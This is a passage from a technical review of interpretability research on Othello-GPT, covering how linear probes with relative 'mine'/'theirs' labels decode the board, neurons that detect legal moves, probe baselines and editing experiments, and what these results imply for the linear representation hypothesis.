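Nanda and colleagues measured this by applying the output matrix to the activations after each layer, as if the network had ended there. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the highest-scoring move was illegal. For a network with random weights, the figure was 85.6%.

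| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top move illegal (%) | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

After a single layer, the network's top-ranked move is legal in almost four of five positions, long before the network represents the board accurately. Each layer from the second to the fifth cuts the error rate by between a quarter and two fifths. The last three layers each cut it by more than two thirds, which suggests that most of the exact checking happens late in the network.

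Giving a legal move the highest probability is a modest achievement, because the network also has to give every illegal move a low probability. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from the network's predictions, and 885 contained no illegal move. The 7.1% they report for move 58 appears to be cumulative. Their appendix defines it as the probability, calculated from the network's predictions, of an illegal move at any point up to then, rather than at that move alone.

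### One neuron that detects a legal square

Neuron 1393 in the sixth layer, which led Nanda to the relative code, shows how ownership becomes legality. It responds to a line on which C1 is empty, D2 is "theirs" and E3 is "mine". An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a function called GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. It then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. Let q be 1 if C1 is empty and 0 if it is filled. A neuron with the input

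8 [q(C1) − r(D2) + r(E3) − 2.5]

receives 4 when all three conditions hold, and GELU passes this on almost unchanged. In every other case the input is at most −4, and GELU returns almost nothing. Since q and r are linearly readable, the network can build this sum into the neuron's input weights.

The real neuron fits this pattern less exactly, but Nanda could still see the pattern in its weights. The input weights align with the probe's directions for these three conditions, and the output vector points mainly along u(C1).

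When C1 is legal along several lines at once, several neurons raise its score. All legal moves should still end up with the same probability, so some later component has to even out the scores. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* leaves the last layer out of part of its analysis because that layer seems to make this kind of adjustment, which simple rules explain poorly.

That study searched systematically for neurons of this kind by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicted the neuron's activation from the relative board, the latest move and the latest flips, using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Neurons that follow such rules were most common in the sixth and seventh layers. Across these two layers, the share of favourite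 moves that are illegal falls from 4.9% to 0.4%.

To test whether the neurons behave as the trees predict, the researchers chose two lines for each of the 60 playable squares, each of which could make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons that respond to the first line, then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the second did. The square's score fell by an average of 1.61 in the first group and 0.72 in the second. The difference was larger outside the central 4 × 4 block, where the average falls were 1.85 and 0.68.

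The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions they appear to compute, but don't account for all of them. Even outside the central block, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in only 34% of the positions where the chosen line made it legal, and in 8% of the others. The researchers conclude that they haven't found all the mechanisms involved.

*othello gpt 0* found a similar neuron in its smaller network. The neuron responds when F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine", and it raises the score of F2. But the direction for a legal F2 overlaps with the directions for "theirs" on E3 and "mine" on D4, which form another line that would make F2 legal. When the neuron marks F2 as legal, it therefore also slightly changes the encoded owners of the discs on E3 and D4, which played no part in activating it. The post gives this as the reason board probes become less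 accurate in the network's last layers.

### Legal moves that come before the board

If the network derived legal moves only from a finished board, it should always get the board right before the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this at each position by comparing the earliest layer at which their probe labelled all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the output matrix ranked every legal move above every illegal one.

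In the first few moves, the board and the legal moves sometimes became correct at the same layer. The authors suspect memorisation, since there are few possible openings. For most of the first half of the game, the board became correct first. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board. This became more common towards the end of the game, as did positions in which the probe never got the whole board right.

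The strict criterion may partly explain this. The probe has to label every disc correctly, including those that don't affect any legal move, and late in the game there are more discs to label and fewer empty squares to rank. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two weaker requirements for the board: getting 90% of the squares correct, or getting only the squares that make each legal move playable correct. Late in the game, the moves still sometimes came before the board.

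The comparison also favours the board because each layer has its own trained board probe, while the output matrix fits only the last layer. The matrix may therefore miss legality that an earlier layer stores in a slightly different direction. A pass can't explain the result either, because if the labels ignore it, they give every disc the wrong owner, and the position counts as one where the board never becomes correct.

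Nanda and colleagues propose that the network has simpler ways to find legal moves late in the game. It might combine emptiness with features such as being next to the edge or surrounded by "mine" discs. Sometimes emptiness alone is enough. If all four remaining empty squares are legal, the network only has to rank them above the filled ones, and it has already computed which squares are empty by the end of the first layer's attention. If three of the four are legal, it still has a one in four chance of ranking them correctly using no information about who owns the discs.

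The errors reported in *othello gpt 0* are consistent with this. Its network always ranked a legal move highest during the first 11 moves and on the last one, when only one square is empty. Its error rate was highest on move 27 of 32, at 1.4%, compared with 0.03% overall.

Even with shortcuts, the network still uses its encoding of the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited the encoded ownership of discs after move 30, its predictions averaged 0.112 errors measured against the altered board, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network may run several computations side by side, or make a rough prediction in early layers and refine it later using the board.

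The network's encoding of the board also becomes less accurate towards the end, possibly because predicting legal moves doesn't require the whole board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) supports this explanation. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and when the study's fine-tuned Othello models reconstructed a board incorrectly, its legal moves often still matched those of the true board. The models had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

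Rofin and colleagues traced this to the training signal. They trained an Othello network and estimated how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing had each contributed to its encoding of individual squares. Direct learning helped with squares that affect the next legal moves (95% interval 2.9 to 12.4 on their scale) but had no clear effect on squares that don't (−4.7 to 2.7). The encoding of the latter came from circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) and, to a lesser extent, pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1).

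Near the end of a game, fewer discs lie on a line that matters for any remaining move, and there are fewer later positions in which they could be useful. Both direct learning and pre-caching should then weaken, which would explain why the encoded board becomes less accurate even if the network's method still works. Comparing probe accuracy on relevant and irrelevant squares at each move would test this.

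### Probes that recognise illegal moves

Cao and colleagues asked whether the activations show that a move has broken the rules. They distinguished three violations: moving to a filled square, moving to an empty square where neither player could flank any discs, and moving to an empty square that would be legal only for the opponent.

The last violation, a move that is legal only for the opponent, is directly relevant to the relative frame. A legal move needs a run of "theirs" discs that ends in a "mine" disc. A move that is legal only for the opponent has a run of "mine" discs that ends in a "theirs" disc, and no run of "theirs" that ends in "mine". The two cases can look the same in black and white, so telling them apart requires knowing whose turn it is.

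To train their probes, Cao and colleagues took positions from 800 games and replaced the next move with an illegal one of each of three kinds, so the versions of a game differed only in the last move. A linear probe on the activations after the sixth layer distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which chose between "legal" and the three violations, was 77.6% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

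These probes read the activations at a move's position, after the network has received the move, so they test whether a move already made was legal. The output layer identifies the squares open to the next player. The two results therefore concern different properties, although both are called legality.

This also explains why moves to filled squares were the hardest to recognise, with an F1 score of 0.64 compared with an average of 0.82 for the other three classes. Once a move is in the list, its square counts as filled whether or not it was empty before. The low score would otherwise be puzzling, because emptiness is the easiest part of the board for the network, so a probe for squares open to the next player should find filled ones with almost no errors.

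The network's training games contained no illegal moves, so it was never trained to recognise them. The probes may instead rely largely on the flipped feature, since a legal move flips at least one disc and an illegal one flips none. A move that is legal only for the opponent resembles a move made after a pass, when one player moves twice in a row, and the training games did include passes. The network may therefore process such a move as if a player had passed, and assign the flips to the other side. Comparing the probes' outputs with the flips that the network encodes after each illegal move would test both explanations.

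Cao and colleagues also report that the directions for the three violations have negative cosine similarity with one another, which they attribute to the classes being mutually exclusive. Much of this negative similarity follows from their method. They subtract the average of the four class directions from each one, so the results add up to zero before they are scaled to unit length. Four vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average cosine similarity of −⅓, regardless of what the network encodes.

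They also found a sign of illegal moves that can be used without training on labels. Activations at successive positions tend to be closer together than usual over the four steps that begin with an illegal move. A score based on this ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It works best, at 76%, for moves that flank nothing for either player.

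Under the update rule alone, steps should be longer after illegal moves, because more ownership labels change. A move that flips nothing changes the label of every disc already on the board, while a legal move leaves its flipped discs as "theirs". The shorter steps must therefore come from something else in the activations, perhaps the missing flips themselves or less definite predictions for the next move.

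None of this shows whether the network represents the opponent's legal squares before anyone moves there. The network would need this information to recognise a pass, but not to predict an ordinary move. A linear probe trained to identify those squares at the position before the move could answer the question with the data Cao and colleagues already use.

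## How much the probe scores show

A linear probe with relative labels reads the board from Othello-GPT's activations with up to 99.6% accuracy. This figure alone shows only that researchers can decode the board. To show that the network, not the probe, computed the board, they also need comparisons with untrained networks and with simple summaries of the moves. They need interventions to test whether the network uses the encoded board to predict moves. The evidence for Othello-GPT is good on all three points, but probes also succeed in late layers where changing the encoded board has no effect.

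### Decoding the board

Decoding the board from Othello-GPT's activations is weak evidence that the model computes the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from any activations that preserve the move list. For this reason, the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes may have computed the board themselves.

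Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed measuring this risk by training the same kind of probe on a control task, designed so that only the probe can learn it. In Othello, a control task could assign a random label to each combination of latest move and move number. A probe could learn these labels only by storing them in its own weights. Hewitt and Liang call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer and about as accurate.

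The relative probe has only 1,536 weights per square. It can add up signals in the activations, but it can't compute which discs a move flips, because that depends on several squares at once. It could still use simpler patterns, such as which squares are usually empty at a given stage of the game, so its score should be compared with a baseline.

### Untrained networks and typical boards

One baseline uses no activations and always predicts the most common state of each square at each move number, as found by Nanda and colleagues in 60,000 training games. It is right for 61.8% of squares. A linear probe with absolute labels, applied to the trained network's embedding before any layer has run, is only slightly more accurate, at 62.2%.

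Nanda and colleagues' other baseline, a linear probe on a network with random weights, scored only about 35%. This seems too low, since always answering "empty" gets about half the squares right, and Li and colleagues found that linear probes with absolute labels were 71% to 73% accurate on an untrained network. Random guessing among three labels would score close to 35%, so perhaps Nanda and colleagues applied the trained network's probe to the random network without retraining it. They describe the probe as trained on the random network, but in a similar baseline for move predictions they applied the trained network's output matrix to a random network.

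The higher figure is the safer comparison, although a probe with relative labels might score somewhat differently. That figure is close to the 73.4% expected from a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of each disc, so random weights seem to preserve which squares appear in the move list and little else. The relative probe on the trained network is about 26 percentage points more accurate than the higher figure. This supports the claim that the network learned to compute the board, because the probe has the same form in both cases and only the network's training differs.

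### How much of the gap a probe closes

An untrained network shows only what random weights happen to preserve. Garg instead measures how well simple facts about the moves predict the board without any network. He calls this accuracy the floor, and the best accuracy possible from the full input the ceiling. If A is the accuracy of a probe on the activations, F the floor and C the ceiling, the probe recovers the share

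U = (A − F) / (C − F)

of the gap between them. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board, so the formula becomes

U = 1 − (1 − A) / (1 − F)

U is therefore the share of the floor's errors that the probe avoids. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does only as well as the simple inputs, and negative for one that does worse.

Garg built three floors, each adding inputs to the previous one:

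- **Move number:** how many moves the players have made and which square the decoder has to label.
- **Recent moves:** whether the square was among the last four moves, which player moved there, and how far the square is from the latest move.
- **Placement:** whether anyone has ever moved to the square, which player did, and how many moves ago.

With all of these inputs, the floor describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped.

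For the probes, Garg used the network Li and colleagues had trained and eight positions from each of 1,000 new random games. To estimate the floors, he trained linear classifiers, small neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. He kept whichever did best on a separate set of games. The table shows his results in percent.

| Inputs to the floor | Floor, relative labels | Share recovered, relative linear probe | Floor, absolute labels | Share recovered, absolute linear probe | Share recovered, absolute nonlinear probe |
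|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number | 62 | 96 | 62 | 33 | 72 |
| Recent moves added | 66 | 96 | 66 | 24 | 68 |
| Placement added | 81 | 92 | 80 | −30 | 45 |

The lowest baseline uses the same information as guessing the most common state for each square and move number, and both are about 62% accurate.

For the absolute linear probe and the placement floor, the calculation is

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

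The relative linear probe mislabels 1.4% of squares, compared with 19% for its floor, so it avoids about 92% of the floor's errors. The other probe mislabels 26% of squares, which is 30% more errors than its floor of 20%.

The placement floor's inputs show which squares are empty, so nearly all its errors concern who owns a disc. With relative labels, it is wrong about 35% of occupied squares. The relative probe would be wrong about fewer than 3% of them even if all its errors fell on occupied squares. A linear probe can't compute the flips missing from the placement inputs, and Garg's more flexible decoders could not recover them from those inputs either. Comparing the probe with the placement floor gives stronger evidence that the network computed the board than comparing it with an untrained network, because the placement floor is the higher baseline.

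The same activations give the relative probe 92% of the gap, so the negative score for absolute labels doesn't mean that the activations contain less information than the simple inputs. Part of the deficit comes from the decoders. The absolute floor comes from gradient-boosted trees, which can combine the player who placed a disc with the turn to get a colour, an XOR that a linear probe can't compute. When Garg used linear decoders throughout, the absolute floor fell to 76% and the absolute probe's share rose to −7%, while the relative probe's share hardly changed, at 93%. The absolute linear probe's raw accuracy of about 75% is therefore not evidence that the network computes flips.

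A nonlinear probe's share is harder to interpret because its hidden layer could have performed the final step from ownership to colour. Garg trained his probes on relatively few positions and regards their shares as lower bounds. With Li and colleagues' accuracy of 98.3% instead of his 89%, the nonlinear probe's share would rise from 45% to more than 90%, but this would not show whether the hidden layer had performed that step. The relative linear probe has no hidden layer, and its share would be about 98% with the 99.6% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues obtained.

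All these shares depend on the choice of floor. Garg notes that a floor that included rough rules for flips would be higher. His inputs seem to describe each square separately, which leaves out the neighbouring discs that would help predict a flip. However, the floor would have to reach 97.2% before the relative probe's share fell to one half.

Garg also applied the method to published probes that infer a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. Their accuracies range from 94% to 98%, slightly below those of the relative Othello probe. But a classifier that used only the wording of the conversations reached 92% to 98%, so the probes provide almost no evidence that the chatbot had inferred anything about its users. A similar score is much stronger evidence in Othello because the simple inputs explain much less of it.

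### Editing the board with probe directions

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses what the probe finds, which Garg's method doesn't test. They repeated Li and colleagues' intervention with a simpler edit, adding the linear probe's direction for the new label to the activations at every layer instead of adjusting them by gradient descent. Chawla and colleagues later did the same for their altered games. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc in some tests and erased a disc in others, and counted errors as Li and colleagues had. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 test positions.

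| Change to the board | No intervention | Gradient method | Adding a probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These errors always come in pairs. The number of predictions counted equals the number of legal moves on the altered board, so each illegal move predicted takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that at least 95% of the positions had none. After erasures, at least 99% had none.

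The results strongly support the claim that the network uses the board. Adding the direction the probe found produced the legal moves of a different board, which should not have happened if that direction played no part in the predictions. Erasing a disc is an especially demanding test, because in the training games an occupied square never becomes empty. The network's predictions followed the edited board even though that board contradicted the move list.

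Li and colleagues tested which discs matter for a given prediction. For each square, they changed its encoded state and measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the discs that made the move legal had larger effects than almost all other squares. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because expert players choose moves for strategic reasons. Hazineh and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear edits after the sixth layer. A move's score rose when they changed a disc to make the move legal and fell when the change made the move illegal.

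More recent experiments by Lee and colleagues left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. They also used a stricter test, counting every move with a probability above 1% as a prediction, so the number of predictions no longer had to match the number of legal moves. However, they tried ten strengths for each edited square in every test position, or 100 combinations for two squares. Their result shows that some combination of strengths usually works, which is easier to achieve than near-perfect performance at one fixed strength.

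### Edits to one layer

Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers together to change the predictions reliably. They suggest this is because information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, and because the network may repair its computation after an edit, as researchers have observed in language models. In an example from Li and colleagues, an edit after the fifth layer changed the colour of the disc on C4, but the next layer restored the original. The change persisted only after they repeated the edit in later layers.

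Because the edits have to be repeated, the average error is limited evidence about any particular layer. Chawla and colleagues also edited all eight layers at once. They warn that this may change more than necessary, and they leave tests of single layers to future work.

A single edit can be enough to change the network's predicted moves if its strength is right. Nanda reversed the ownership signal for one square after the fifth layer and got the expected moves in several examples, although he had to adjust the edit and did not test it systematically. Baldwin changed two discs with one edit in the fourth layer of his own network. The moves that were now illegal disappeared from its predictions, and the newly legal moves received about the same probability as the other legal ones.

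Single edits can also have side effects. When Baldwin changed the disc on A1 from white to black, the disc on B2 also changed colour in the decoded board. The network then assigned a low probability to B4, which was a legal move on the board he intended but not on the one he had created. He could not tell whether the network stores the two squares along overlapping directions or the probe had learned a correlation between their contents.

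Baldwin avoided this problem by replacing the whole board. He chose the scores that the probe should give every label on every square, collected them in a list y, and calculated new activations

x′ = W⁺y

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the probe's matrix, which finds activations that reproduce these scores as closely as possible. He then overwrote all 512 numbers at the current position. This could destroy anything the network had computed there apart from what the board probe reads. Even so, edits in the middle layers usually produced predictions close to the legal moves on the new board. Across about 28,000 tests, replacement worked best after the fourth and fifth layers, although the probe was most accurate after the sixth. After earlier edits the board mostly reverted to the original, and later edits removed other information that the network needed for its predictions.

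The layer with the most accurate probe is therefore not necessarily the layer where the network relies most on the board.

### Boards that the network no longer uses

Hazineh and colleagues tested each layer separately. They took a partial game with two possible next moves and ran the network on the game with one of them added. They then changed the layer's activations so that the probe decoded the board that the other move would have produced. If the network uses the board from that layer onwards, its final scores should resemble those for the game with the other move. They measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games.

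The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the relative probe was 99.5% accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board in the middle layers and uses it from there to choose moves. This fits the low rate of illegal top moves after the seventh layer, when the network has little left to compute from the board. Accurate probes in the last two layers show that the network computed the board earlier and that it is still present, but not that anything later depends on it.

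Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker late in the game because the network may switch to "surface statistics" as fewer continuations remain. But Nanda and colleagues could still control predictions after move 30 by editing every layer. They also altered only one disc, while Hazineh and colleagues replaced the result of one move with that of another, which can affect many discs. A single edit may be too weak to make a change of that size last.

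Hazineh and colleagues could decode the board from one-layer networks, but their edits to those networks also failed to change the predictions as expected. A network can therefore contain a decodable board without using it to predict moves. The same seems to be true of most of the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity studied.

The one-layer result is weaker evidence about what happens inside that layer. Hazineh and colleagues appear to have edited the activations after the layer, when only the output matrix is left to apply. That matrix is linear and legality isn't a linear function of the board, so no network could work out legal moves from a board at that point. The MLP could, and it runs after the attention heads have collected the earlier moves. Editing the activations between the attention heads and the MLP would show whether a one-layer network uses a partial board before its final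 prediction.

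## What the result did for the linear representation hypothesis

With relative labels ("mine" and "theirs"), Othello-GPT's board encoding no longer looks like an exception to the linear representation hypothesis. How much this supports the hypothesis depends on which version is meant and how freely researchers may choose labels before calling an encoding linear.

### Some, most or all features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their definition, each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ in activation space. If the features have the values z₁, z₂ and so on, the activations are the sum

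x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

This is a substantive claim, because a network could organise its activations in many other ways. The term has spread quickly since then. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. (Their first author is Sewoong Lee, not the Andrew Lee who studied Othello-GPT.)

The definition leaves open how many of a network's features behave this way. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak version, in which networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong version, in which they represent all or the vast majority that way. He considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. A single exception would refute a claim about all features but hardly affect one about the vast majority. Lee, Canby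 and colleagues quote Smith's strong version as a claim about all features, which makes it easier to refute than what he wrote.

The sum also describes only how a network encodes features in its activations, not whether a linear map can recover them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats these as two parts of the hypothesis, linear representation and linear accessibility. A linear probe tests accessibility. Adding the probe's direction to the activations tests whether the network responds to a change in one term of the sum. Both tests succeed for disc ownership in Othello-GPT.

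### Opposite predictions about Othello-GPT

Before Nanda's result, Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed to be a counterexample to the claim that all features are directions. Only nonlinear probes could recover the colours of the pieces, and Li and colleagues described an "emergent nonlinear internal representation" of the board.

Nanda reports that two researchers had disagreed about the explanation. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing its answers from an underlying linear code. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought the network's own code was nonlinear. Nanda learned of their discussion only after his experiments and describes it second-hand, without quoting the prediction. In his account, Olah predicted that a linear code existed, but not what it would encode.

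In his post, Nanda counts the outcome as moderate evidence for the hypothesis, and in their paper he, Lee and Wattenberg credit the hypothesis with "real predictive power". Suppose, for illustration, that one account is that nine in ten features are linear and a rival account is that half are. Finding a linear feature multiplies the odds in favour of the first account by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Finding a nonlinear one would have multiplied them by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. So the success supported the hypothesis somewhat, but a failure would have weakened it more and would have refuted the claim that all features are linear.

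Othello-GPT supports the linear representation hypothesis as much as it would have if someone had found a linear code at the first attempt. The board first looked nonlinear, which lowered the odds of the hypothesis. Nanda's result reversed that drop and added the support that a linear code would have given on its own.

### The nonlinearity in the labels

The calculation assumes that the board would have had a fair chance of turning out nonlinear if the rival account were true. A critic can reply that the chance would have been almost zero, because Nanda was free to change the labels, and that he moved the nonlinearity from the probe into them. Li and colleagues' probe probably used its hidden layer to combine ownership with the turn. The linear probe can do without a hidden layer only because a program has already combined colour with the turn to produce its labels.

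Every network has a linear code for something if any labels are allowed. A researcher can draw a flat boundary anywhere in activation space and label each board position by the side its activations fall on. A linear probe will then predict this label perfectly, even in an untrained network.

Finding a linear label can be nearly as easy when the labels have a meaning. With one occupied square and the rest of the board ignored, there are two possible colours and two possible turns, so the activations form four points. There are three ways to divide these points into two pairs: by colour, by turn or by ownership. If the points lie in a plane and no three are on a line, a straight line can separate the pairs in at least two of the three cases. The only exception is a division that pairs opposite corners of a quadrilateral. A researcher who may try all three labels is therefore certain to find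 a linear one. In the real network, the other 63 squares spread each point into a cloud, so a linear label isn't guaranteed, but finding one for a single square would still be weak evidence.

Nanda and colleagues discuss the problem with an example that Wattenberg contributed. Suppose a network has learned Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁ m₂ / distance²

and one of its neurons has an activation equal to the square of the distance between two objects. This could be a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The paper concludes that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

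The network's next steps can narrow the choice, however. Squared distance is the more natural feature if the network divides by it to get the force. If the network instead added logarithms, it would compute

log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log(distance)

The logarithm of squared distance is twice the logarithm of distance, so both would lie along the same direction and the question would not arise. Knowing how later layers use a neuron gives a researcher better grounds for naming its feature than knowing only its activations.

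The example also understates how much relabelling helped in Othello. Squared distance always rises with distance, so a linear probe for one does fairly well when the network stores the other. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe that reads squared distance explains 94% of the variation in distance. In Othello-GPT, however, a linear probe trained on black and white labels identifies the colour of each disc little better than chance.

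### What limits the choice of labels

Swapping the colours and the player to move leaves the legal moves in Othello unchanged, so legality can depend on ownership alone but not on colour or turn alone. A researcher could therefore have chosen relative labels from the rules without looking at the network. This means the labels are not arbitrary, although nobody predicted them this way. This symmetry doesn't force a network to adopt relative labels, since linear probes read colour well in some chess networks even though most rules of chess treat the two players alike.

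The relative labels also follow one rule for the whole board. If researchers could reverse the label of any square after any move, they would have 64 × 60 = 3,840 separate choices in a 60-move game and could fit almost any pattern. Relative coding instead applies a single sign to the whole board after each move, and the rules of the game determine that sign. This gives researchers little freedom to fit the labels to the activations. The 64 squares aren't independent confirmations, though, because one training process produced all of their encodings.

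It also matters that Nanda took the rule from a single neuron and then found that it worked for the whole board, rather than trying out labels until a probe succeeded. Hazineh and colleagues later applied the same labels to newly trained networks, and Chawla and colleagues applied them to networks trained on altered games. The labels were fixed by then, and each of these tests could have failed.

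Interventions provide evidence that labels alone can't. Pushing the activations along the ownership directions produces the legal moves of the altered board, with few errors. Pushing them across an arbitrary boundary should not do this, even if the label it defines is easy to read. Successful edits don't by themselves show which label is right, because Li and colleagues' edits also worked with colour labels. The same vector makes a disc "mine" on both players' turns, which a vector for colour could not do, and this is stronger evidence for ownership.

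Together these constraints answer most of the objection as far as Othello-GPT is concerned. The objection still holds against the weak version of the hypothesis in general. As Lee, Canby and colleagues point out, someone who believes that some features are linear can dismiss every exception as not being one of them. They therefore want each claim to name the network, the place in the network, the feature and the data. On their definition, a feature y is linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a constant vector k for which

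average loss of (W x + k), compared with y ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance set in advance. A separate condition, for whether the network uses the feature, is that a specified edit to x changes the output as it should.

If the loss is the error rate and ε is 1%, ownership in Othello-GPT meets the first condition after the seventh layer, with an error of 0.4%, but colour fails it, with an error of about 25%. The two results no longer seem to contradict each other, because they concern different features. In the last two layers, ownership still meets the first condition but not the second, because the single-layer edits by Hazineh and colleagues had no effect there.

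### What a nonlinear code looks like

Some results would have counted against a linear code in Othello-GPT even with a fair choice of labels. One would have been a nonlinear probe reading ownership far more accurately than a linear one, but Garg found them equally accurate. Another would have been edits along fixed directions failing to change the model's predicted moves while more flexible edits succeeded.

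*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports results of the second kind in another type of network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores its information about the sequence in one vector, which it updates at each step. The researchers trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. The vectors had between 48 and 1,024 numbers, and networks of every size repeated at least 95% of sequences exactly.

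Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, meaning a set of directions reserved for it. To test this, they replaced the contents of the supposed subspace with those from another sequence and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and finally a code based on magnitude. The table shows the percentage of edits of each kind that worked.

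| Size of the vector | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair of tokens | Magnitude code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

In the magnitude code, all positions share the same directions and differ in scale. In simplified form, the vector for a sequence of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on is

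h = c₁e(t₁) + c₂e(t₂) + …

where e(t) is a vector for token t and cⱼ is a scaling factor that belongs to position j. Replacing token A with token B at position j means adding cⱼ[e(B) − e(A)]. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can recover the tokens by removing one layer after another. No direction belongs to the third position alone, so a linear probe can't isolate it.

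This counterexample refutes the claim that all features in all networks are directions, but it departs from linearity less than it may appear to. The edits that worked were still vector additions, so on this description the network writes its features as a sum. The features are not linearly accessible, however, because the same token at two positions gives parallel vectors that differ only in length.

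The smallest networks rely on the magnitude code, while those with 512 or more numbers in their hidden state have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to use separate subspaces when they have enough space for the task. Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions for a board that needs at most 124, so if this explanation is right, we would expect its code to be linear. Finding a linear code there gives little evidence about networks that are short of space.

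### Square vectors and content vectors

Even when a linear probe succeeds, its list of directions may not fully describe how the network represents information. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, ask how a network that represents a set of features as a weighted sum can also represent relations among them. Smith gives the example of a network that represents three shapes in three colours. A researcher might list nine features, one for every coloured shape, when the network combines three colours with three shapes. The linear probe for Othello is like the list of nine features. Nothing in its 192 directions shows that "C4 is mine" and "C4 is theirs" concern the same square.

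Lee and colleagues looked for this missing structure with their probe of the form r(s)ᵀB f(c), called a tensor product probe. The idea comes from Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 proposed that networks could store a structured object by multiplying a vector for each role with a vector for whatever fills that role. In Othello the roles are squares and the fillers are their contents. Each square s has a vector r(s), each content c has a vector f(c), and the board is the sum

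B = r(s₁)f(c₁)ᵀ + r(s₂)f(c₂)ᵀ + … + r(s₆₄)f(c₆₄)ᵀ

where cᵢ is the content of square sᵢ. Each term is a small table of numbers, one for every pairing of an entry in r with an entry in f.

An ordinary linear probe has 192 × 512 = 98,304 weights. With 52 numbers per square and two per content, the tensor product probe has

64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582

weights. That is about 57.5% as many, and it is still 99% accurate. However, most of the saving has nothing to do with the structure of the board. One of the three directions for each square is redundant, and a linear probe with two directions per square would need only 128 × 512 = 65,536 weights, or 67% of the original number. Only the further reduction to 57.5% comes from describing 64 squares with 52 numbers each.

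The form of the probe requires two numbers per content. If each content had only one number, its score for a square would be that number times a factor common to all the contents. The content with the largest or smallest number would always score highest, depending on the factor's sign, so the probe could never pick the content with the middle number.

To find out whether the structure of the board matters, Lee and colleagues compared their tensor product probe with the linear probe cut down to 80 independent directions, which has about as many weights but is only 85% accurate. The comparison favours the tensor product probe because Lee and colleagues trained it to label squares correctly, whereas the cut-down probe only preserves the original weights as closely as possible. A linear probe trained with the 80-direction limit from the start would be a fairer comparison.

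The tensor product probe also contains the ordinary linear probe. Since B is a linear function of the activations, the score for each pair of square and content is linear too. Multiplying out the weights gives a direction

w(s, c) = Mᵀ vec(r(s) f(c)ᵀ)

where M is the matrix that computes B from the activations and vec writes a table as one long list. Lee and colleagues compared these 192 directions with those of separately trained linear probes. With 64 numbers per square they matched almost perfectly, and with 56 they were still very similar.

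The match at 64 was bound to occur because, as Lee and colleagues explain, a probe of that size can give every square its own pair of directions, which makes it equivalent to an ordinary linear probe. A probe with 52 numbers is restricted, because its 64 square vectors can't all be independent. At least 12 of them are weighted sums of the others, and the same weights must produce both the ownership direction and the empty direction of each such square. The 99% accuracy shows that a decoder can meet this restriction with hardly any loss.

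The linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. Each direction comes from pairing a square vector with a content vector and passing the result through M. The full list of directions is enough to read the board, but it doesn't show which directions share a square or a content.

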